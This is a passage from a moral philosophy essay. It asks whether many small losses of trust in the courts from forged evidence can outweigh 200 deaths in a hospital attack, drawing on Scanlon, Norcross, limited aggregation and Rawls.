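The difficulty may come partly from trying to weigh something that should be forbidden. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick distinguished goals, which people should promote as far as they can, from "side constraints", which limit how they may do so. If a side constraint forbids punishing the innocent, a judge may not convict one innocent person even to prevent two other wrongful convictions.

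Putting a monetary value on a wrong can justify committing it whenever the financial gain is larger. Suppose officials value each false accusation at €30,000, the minimum payment to a Dutch victim. A policy that falsely accuses 100 parents then costs €3 million, so it passes a cost-benefit test if it recovers €4 million from real fraudsters. Most people would say the officials shouldn't have run that calculation. With a higher value per accusation, this policy would fail the test, but another that recovered enough money would still pass.

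In practice, constraints and weights are harder to separate. The Dutch regulator found that the tax authority could have achieved its aim less intrusively, and that distinguishing people by nationality was out of proportion to that aim. This is a kind of weighing rather than an absolute ban on such distinctions, although it starts from a presumption against them and requires the state to justify them. Many philosophers would also allow a constraint to give way if keeping it would lead to thousands of deaths, and then they need at least a rough idea of how serious the wrong is.

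A constraint also applies to the person about to act. It forbids the courts in Event B to convict people on unchecked evidence, wherever Event B ranks. It doesn't settle how a minister should divide spending between stopping forgers and protecting hospitals, because she isn't committing either wrong herself. She needs weights for that decision. She could sensibly use both the constraint and the weights by ordering the courts to check disputed evidence regardless of any ranking, then ranking only the harm that would remain.

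The theories differ most in whether they rank the two events at all. In the table, "no ordering" means someone could accept the whole theory and still not know which event is worse.

| Theory | What is bad about Event B | Which event is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure and suffering | Distress, mainly after the discovery | B if each person-year of lost trust costs more than 0.0028 points of life satisfaction, leaving out the property in A |
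| Satisfied desires | People don't get the honest courts they want | B if people would pay more than $479 to avoid each person-year of lost trust |
| Objective goods | Lost liberty, security and reputation, though the public gains knowledge | No ordering |
| Feinberg's setbacks to interests | Wrongful convictions, and many small acts that together damage the courts | A, if one victim is compared with one victim; no ordering of the totals |
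| Kantian dignity | Courts punish people without properly checking the evidence | No ordering |
| Pettit's freedom from domination | Forgers have unchecked power over others | B for domination; no ordering once deaths count |
| Anderson's equal standing | People whose word counts for little are easiest to convict | B for lost standing; no ordering once deaths count |
| Capabilities | People can't rely on the courts | B, unless a life has more than 10,000 times the weight of being able to rely on the courts |
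| Expressive harm | The state treats defendants as not worth a proper check | B for expressive harm; no ordering once deaths count |
| Hampton's moral injury | Each wrongly convicted person appears to be worth less | B is probably worse for moral injury; no ordering once deaths count |
| Nozick's symbolic utility | Forgery in court stands for a broken promise of justice | No ordering, because the symbolic term has no measure |
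| Adler's sceptical view | Only the effects and the ordinary wrongs | No ordering until the assessor chooses a theory of those |

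## Scanlon's transmitter room: can many small losses outweigh a death?

Every break-even figure for Event B so far comes from adding up small losses across millions of people. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon thinks some losses should not be added up like this. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he imagines a man called Jones trapped in the transmitter room of a television station. Equipment has fallen on his arm, and he is getting extremely painful electric shocks. Freeing him would take the station off the air for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that millions are watching. His injury won't get worse if the rescuers wait, but the match has another hour to run.

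If 5 million people are watching, they stand to lose 1.25 million hours of football, or about 143 years. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, has to weigh that against Jones's hour of agony, and will leave him there if enough people are watching. Scanlon thinks the station should rescue him at once, however many viewers there are. If he is right about an hour of pain, the viewers' losses presumably couldn't outweigh a death either.

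His reason comes from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that people may object to a principle only on their own behalf, so their objections have to be compared one by one. Jones objects to an hour of electric shocks, and each viewer objects to missing fifteen minutes of a match. Jones's objection is stronger than any single viewer's, and nobody can object to the viewers' combined loss of 143 years of football because no one person suffers it.

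In Event B, each of two million adults can complain of having lost confidence in the courts for five years. None of these complaints is nearly as serious as that of any of the 200 patients who died in Event A. Event A is therefore worse, and it would still be worse if 200 million people had lost confidence.

Contractualists can add up losses within one person's life. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, discusses Derek Parfit's example of a single act of pollution that shortens other people's lives by less than a minute. Many such acts can shorten the same person's life by weeks. Similarly, one forged recording makes no difference to most citizens, but thousands could leave each of them unable to rely on the courts. Each citizen's complaint is about the combined effect of all the forgeries over all five years.

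Scanlon also thinks everyone has strong reason to want "security", meaning justified confidence that others won't treat them in certain ways. In Event B, citizens lost this security when the forgeries began, because their confidence in the courts was no longer justified. The polls fell later because citizens had found out.

### Thirty-five hours each

Full aggregation is the view that enough small losses, added together, can always outweigh a large one. Suppose the 200 people killed in Event A would each have lived another 40 years. Together they lost 8,000 years of life. Divided among the two million adults who lost trust in Event B, that is about 35 hours each, or about 70 seconds a day over five years. If losing trust in the courts for those five years is worse for the average person than losing 35 hours of life, full aggregation implies that Event B is worse than Event A.

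Hospital patients might have only 20 years left, which would halve the figure to 17.5 hours. If 40 years of life are worth $14.2 million, one year is worth $355,000, and the $1.95 billion by which Event A's property damage exceeds Event B's direct costs equals about 5,500 years of life. Adding those years to the original estimate raises the break-even loss to 59 hours each, which is the earlier figure of $479 a year expressed in time.

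Health economists convert illness into years of life in a similar way. They ask people how many years of a long life with some condition they would give up to be free of it. Someone who thinks nine healthy years are as good as ten years with a bad back values a year with a bad back at 0.9 of a healthy year. At the break-even point of 35 hours, a year without trust in the courts would be worth 0.9992 of a healthy year.

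Probably no one could answer so precisely. An average answer of 0.999 would put Event B first, while 0.9995 would put Event A first.

The conversion also assumes that lost trust makes a person's own life worse, which is doubtful for a citizen who never deals with the courts.

The largest assumption is that taking 35 hours of life from each of two million people is as bad as taking 40 years from each of 200. Dying 35 hours early is a very small loss, but someone who dies 40 years early may never see her children grow up. The calculation can't be used to answer Scanlon, because it assumes that such losses can be added across people.

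### Norcross's headaches

Norcross (1997) argues for adding small losses together in *Comparing Harms*, claiming that enough mild headaches would be worse than a death. He suggests that one death is less bad than a million broken legs, which are less bad than ten billion mild headaches. If both steps are right, it seems to follow that the death is less bad than the headaches.

Similar steps lead from a death to lost trust. One death is less bad than some number of innocent people each spending ten years in prison. Those prison terms are less bad than a much larger number of innocent people each spending a month there, and so on, down to a vast number who merely stop trusting the courts. Anyone who thinks no amount of lost trust could outweigh a death has to reject one of these steps or deny that the steps can be joined.

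Norcross finds both options implausible. Rejecting a step means believing that one case of some harm is worse than any number of cases of a slightly lesser harm. Someone who rejected his first step, from death to severe injury, would have to think it worse for one person to die than for everyone in the universe to be severely mutilated.

But the argument shows only that some number of small losses can outweigh a death. If it took 10 billion people losing trust to outweigh one death, a country of 10 million adults would have too few people. Someone can therefore accept Norcross's conclusion and still rank Event A first.

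Norcross also points out that people trade lives for convenience. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would almost certainly save many American lives each year, but most people don't think the government is obliged to impose one. Suppose a higher limit saved two million drivers 70 seconds a day for five years and killed 200 people. If an hour saved on the road is worth as much as an hour of extra life, this trade matches the break-even point between Events A and B.

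He looks for a moral difference between allowing fast driving and killing an innocent person to cure headaches, and rejects eight candidates. One is that drivers accept the danger, which he rejects because children and pedestrians die too. Another is that nobody knows in advance who the victims will be, but a law to execute two randomly chosen voters would be no better than one that named them. A third is that a government that sets a high speed limit doesn't kill anyone, but most people would be just as appalled by a man who let a baby drown so that he could catch a train and deliver a headache cure. The drowning case is the closest to a minister's choice, because a minister who spent the money on checking evidence would be letting hospital patients die, not killing them.

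Norcross allows that he may have missed a difference, and he mostly considers the possible differences one at a time. Fast driving combines two of them, because nobody knows who will die and nearly everyone at risk also benefits. In his random executions example, the voters at risk don't benefit. Fast driving may be acceptable because of this combination. If so, it doesn't show that convenience for some people can outweigh the deaths of others.

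### Counting only losses close to a death

Refusing to add losses at all is also a problem. An assessor who compares only the strongest complaint on each side would judge an attack that kills 200 patients no worse than an attack that kills one, and a ranking of catastrophes has to distinguish the two.

Limited aggregation is a compromise in which a loss counts against a death only if it is serious enough to be "relevant" to the death. The philosopher Frances Kamm developed the idea, and *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) defends a version of it. Voorhoeve would save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one from death, but he would save the one rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm.

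His test for relevance is whether a person could permissibly save herself from the loss instead of saving a stranger's life. Steuwer explains the reasoning in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*. A person may plausibly refuse to become paraplegic to save a stranger, so paraplegia can be weighed against a death. She may not let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so she can hardly complain if a rescuer saves the stranger instead of sparing her the headache.

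Few people would think it permissible to let a stranger die in order to keep their own trust in the courts. So on Voorhoeve's test, the two million losses of trust aren't weighed against the deaths in Event A, and Event A is worse.

#### Horton's objection

Joe Horton argues that limited aggregation leads to inconsistent choices. Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, illustrates this with a hospital that can send its resources to only one of two wards. Ward A has one dying patient, and Ward B has 1,000 people who will each lose a finger. Under limited aggregation, lost fingers don't count against a death, so the hospital chooses Ward A.

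Then 100 people who will each lose a limb arrive in Ward A, and five such people arrive in Ward B. A lost limb does count against a death, and Hart assumes that five lost limbs outweigh one death. Some versions of limited aggregation match Ward B's five limbs against Ward A's death, and then Ward B's 1,000 fingers against Ward A's 100 limbs. Ward B's losses outweigh Ward A's in both comparisons, so on these versions the hospital should switch to Ward B, although Ward A has just received 20 times as many new patients with the same injury.

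Hart agrees that this result is absurd, and thinks limited aggregationists should give up any version that leads to it. But he accepts that they can't avoid a different problem, which comes from combining choices:

| Choice | First group | Second group | Whom to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 death | 5 lost limbs | Second |
| Two | 100 cases of paraplegia | 1,000 lost fingers | Second |
| Both together | 1 death and 100 cases of paraplegia | 5 lost limbs and 1,000 lost fingers | First |

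The second group is preferred in each separate choice, but the first is preferred when the choices are combined. Hart doesn't think this reversal is a decisive objection, because combining things can change their value. A football team with individually worse players can still win if they play well together.

The result would be awkward for a minister, though. If protecting hospitals helped the first group and checking evidence helped the second, she could rightly put checking evidence first in each of two regions but protecting hospitals first in the country as a whole. She could not then use separate regional rankings of the risks to decide how to spend the national budget.

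Steuwer tries to repair limited aggregation by giving anyone with a strong claim a veto. In the first example, the dying patient could veto counting the fingers if counting them would cost him his life. Hart replies that Steuwer's version still leads to a form of the absurd result. Horton also finds unacceptable results in cases where people face risks and make several decisions. Wu (2021) answers in *Aggregation and Reductio* that the same conflict arises without risk, and blames the principles Horton uses to connect one decision with the next.

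These problems make limited aggregation hard to turn into a scoring method, but none of them is a reason to count mild headaches against a death. The difficulty is greatest for events that mix severe harms with slight ones, as Events A and B both do.

### If the innocent are in prison

The description of Event B omits how many people the courts wrongly convicted. Suppose the forgeries put 4,000 innocent people in prison for five years each, and a year in prison is half as good as a year of freedom. That equals 10,000 lost years of life, more than the 8,000 in Event A, even without counting the lost trust. With full aggregation, Event B is then worse, leaving aside the property damage in Event A.

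Limited aggregation could now give the same answer. A person may surely refuse to spend five years in prison to save a stranger's life, so wrongful imprisonment is serious enough to be weighed against a death. There would be 20 prisoners for every patient killed, and on the figures above 16 prisoners equal one death. If an assessor compared only one person with another, Event A would still be worse, because dying is worse than five years in prison.

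The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that contractualists can count disrespect as a burden of its own. A prisoner jailed without a proper check of the evidence can therefore also complain of this expressive harm. This strengthens her complaint, but probably not enough to make it as serious as a death.

The harm from lost trust may be concentrated too. For most of the two million it might be a passing annoyance, but the woman with the threatening voicemails could spend years in fear. If the whole loss of 8,000 years fell on 20,000 people like her, each would lose nearly five months. Arguably, a person may refuse to give up five months of her life for a stranger. A limited aggregationist therefore needs to know how the loss is distributed, while a full aggregationist needs only the total.

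### A loss to a shared institution

The harm in Event B may be one large loss to the country rather than a sum of private losses, because the courts belong to everybody, including the eight million adults whose opinion of them didn't change. If so, Scanlon's objection to adding up many small losses doesn't apply.

But calling a loss "shared" doesn't make it large. Otherwise a television executive could justify not rescuing Jones by calling the World Cup broadcast a shared national occasion. Someone still has to judge how bad the damage to the courts is compared with 200 deaths, and can no longer do so by counting the people who lost trust. Scanlon's theory doesn't provide a way to compare them either, since it lets people object to a principle only because of how it affects them.

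The idea is more convincing if the damage eventually reaches individuals. One witness who refuses to testify makes little difference to a court, but if half of all witnesses refused, trials would collapse. Each citizen would then lose the protection of the law, which is far worse for her than thinking less of judges, and she could object to that loss on her own behalf.

Like Feinberg, Scanlon can explain why the forgers act wrongly even if no single forgery does noticeable damage. In his view, if people need some practice to avoid a result that everyone has strong reason not to want, and a fair version of that practice is widely accepted, breaking it is wrong. Giving honest evidence is such a practice. This explanation doesn't require adding up anyone's losses, but it only covers what forgers may do, so it doesn't rank Event B against Event A.

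### People's chances or their fates

A minister who sets a budget in advance doesn't know who would die in Event A or go to prison in Event B. She can compare people's prospects before the event ("ex ante") or what eventually happens to them ("ex post"), and her choice affects whether Scanlon's objection applies.

Suppose all 10 million adults face the same risks. If Event A happens, each has a 1 in 50,000 chance of losing 40 years of life, an expected loss of about seven hours. If Event B happens, each has a 1 in 5 chance of losing trust. If losing trust is as bad as losing 35 hours of life, the expected loss is again seven hours. Judging by prospects therefore gives the same break-even point as full aggregation, but it compares two risks within each adult's own life instead of weighing one person's loss against another's.

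The same reasoning explains why someone who agrees with Scanlon about Jones can accept fast driving. If each person gains more from shorter journeys than she loses from a slightly higher risk of death, nobody has a complaint beforehand. But as Norcross would point out, a pedestrian who never travels by car does have a complaint.

People rarely face equal risks, though. Suppose only 100,000 seriously ill people depend on the hospitals enough for the attack to kill them. Each would have a 1 in 500 chance of dying, an expected loss of 29 days of life. They would have a much stronger complaint than anyone has about losing seven hours, so Event A would be worse. In Event B, the risk of a false conviction may also fall mainly on certain people, such as those with a vindictive former partner.

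Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, uses contractualism's own terms to challenge judging a policy by each person's prospects. A natural worry is that a policy may be certain to kill 200 people even though each person's risk is tiny. Telling a dying person that her odds were good doesn't seem to justify her death to her. The minister's decision could also depend on not knowing who will die. If a sealed envelope contained the names of the 200 future victims, opening it would turn 200 slight complaints into overwhelming ones.

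Judging by fates has a worse problem. It would forbid almost everything, because even building hospitals, like building television transmitters, occasionally kills a worker. For a budget set years ahead, prospects seem the better guide, provided the minister looks separately at groups who face unusual danger. Once the attack has started, the dying patients are in Jones's position. The government should then move its computer specialists from the courts to the hospitals, however many people would trust the courts less as a result.

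### Rawls's priority of liberty

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls orders losses differently, by kind rather than by size. His first principle gives everyone equal basic liberties, including freedom of speech, the right to vote and freedom from arbitrary arrest. It takes priority over his second, on social and economic inequality. A society may therefore restrict a basic liberty only to protect liberty, and never for economic gain, however large.

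Suppose a version of Event A destroys $2 billion of property but kills nobody. If Event B deprives people of a basic liberty, Rawls's priority of liberty suggests that Event B is worse, even if the attack had destroyed $200 billion. An assessor who followed this rule would reject any scale that equates a loss of liberty with a dollar figure.

The rule doesn't settle how the real Event A compares with Event B. It ranks liberty above economic gain, not above life, and people killed in an attack lose all their liberties. Rawls was also writing about designing a society's institutions, not ranking disasters, and he thought the priority held only in reasonably favourable conditions. In worse conditions, the priority can be hard to accept. Few people would give up $200 billion to prevent one wrongful night in a cell if a country needed that money to have any hospitals.

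Rawls's list of liberties doesn't include trust in the courts. An innocent person in prison has lost her liberty even if nobody discovers the forgery, while someone who wrongly believes that honest courts are corrupt has lost none. This suggests that the priority covers the liberties courts protect, and not people's confidence in the courts.

Rawls does leave some room for confidence, however. He argues that vague laws restrict liberty because people reasonably fear to exercise it. By the same reasoning, a campaigner who stops criticizing a powerful company because it could use a fake recording to have her jailed has lost some of her freedom of speech, even though nobody has arrested her.

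The priority rule applies only if her fear is reasonable. Rawls distinguishes a liberty from its worth to the person who has it, and poverty or ignorance can reduce that worth. Someone who never sues because she wrongly thinks all judges are incompetent still has the right to sue, but it is worth less to her, and the priority rule doesn't protect that worth. The rule could cover at most the 6 million person-years of distrust that the earlier example treated as justified, and only for people whose fear stops them from using a basic liberty. The remaining distrust would have to be weighed against money without any priority.
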